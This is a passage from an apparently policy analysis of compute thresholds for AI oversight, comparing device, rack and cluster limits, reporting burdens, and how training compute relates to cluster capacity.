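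A capacity threshold also applies to clusters that only serve models, and the effect on them depends on what the rule requires. BIS estimated that its reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is a negligible burden for the owner of a billion-dollar cluster. A cap or a licence requirement could delay ordinary services and would need a stronger justification. Exempting inference clusters would be risky, because owners can switch many of them to training and because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text.

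As hardware improves, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold. At the FP4 rate, a company with 40 Vera Rubin racks would already have to report under the 2024 proposal, and it would hardly be one of the "well-resourced technology companies" BIS had in mind. Regular updates solve this problem only if officials make them on time. A formula in the rule, such as a fixed percentage increase each year, would be more predictable but could not respond to a sudden change in hardware or algorithms.

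### Capacity and training compute

Laws on AI models often use a different quantity, the total number of operations spent on training. The 2023 order had such a threshold too, at 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Capacity is a rate, so the two are linked by time:

training time = operations / (peak rate × share of peak achieved)

If clusters run at 40% of peak performance, as Pilz and colleagues assume, one with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second takes 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and one a tenth as large takes 290 days. A capacity threshold therefore shows who could train a very large model soon, but not whether anyone is doing so.

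Training compute is a more direct measure than cluster capacity for rules about models, and it depends less on the number format. A given training run needs roughly the same number of multiplications in FP16 and FP8, even though it finishes sooner in FP8. The main disadvantage of training compute is that outsiders cannot easily observe it. A government can count a cluster's chips before training starts, but it must rely on the developer's records to learn how many operations a run used.

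The order combined the two thresholds in its plans for cloud providers. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, a model counted as potentially dangerous in cyberattacks only if its training needed more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster above the capacity threshold. A developer could have avoided this definition by training for about a month on a cluster just below the capacity threshold. Requiring either condition instead of both would have prevented this, but would also have led to more reports about harmless activity.

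### Device, rack and cluster limits compared

| Limit | Ease of checking | Coverage | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | high, before delivery | misses large numbers of weaker chips | new chips soon exceed a fixed limit |
| Rack | low, because a domain can span cabinets | covers fast links but not total capacity | poor, as designs keep changing |
| Cluster or country | moderate with registration, low without | covers total capacity but may miss rented or split clusters | depends on number format and updates |
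| Device and cluster together | moderate | widest, if weaker chips also count | depends on updating both limits |

Device limits are the easiest to check, because nobody has to follow the chip after delivery. But they apply equally to a university with eight GPUs and a developer with 100,000. A government that wants to stop a rival from obtaining the best chips may accept that, but device limits do little for a government that wants to oversee large training runs at home.

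A rack limit would address the fast links that make some inference much more efficient. But officials would have to define a rack, and vendors could redesign their products faster than officials could revise the definition. A limit on link bandwidth per package would be easier to check and would serve much the same purpose.

Cluster limits fit the concern about frontier training best, because a developer needs a large total capacity however the vendor divides it among dies, packages and racks. The case against them is mostly practical, since they depend on knowing where the chips are after delivery, and no rule in the table at the start of this section set up a register of individual chips.

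Using both kinds of limit seems most workable. A low device threshold would determine which chips to register, and a cluster threshold in TPP would determine which owners and large tenants have to report or need permission. The diffusion rule came close to this but counted only the most powerful chips. Counting all data-centre chips with a TPP above 1,600, the lower limit in the current device rules, would include the H20 and exclude most of the chips too weak to matter. Such a system would be easiest to justify for reporting, because a mistaken threshold there would create some paperwork, while a mistaken cap could stop a legitimate project or let a prohibited one proceed.
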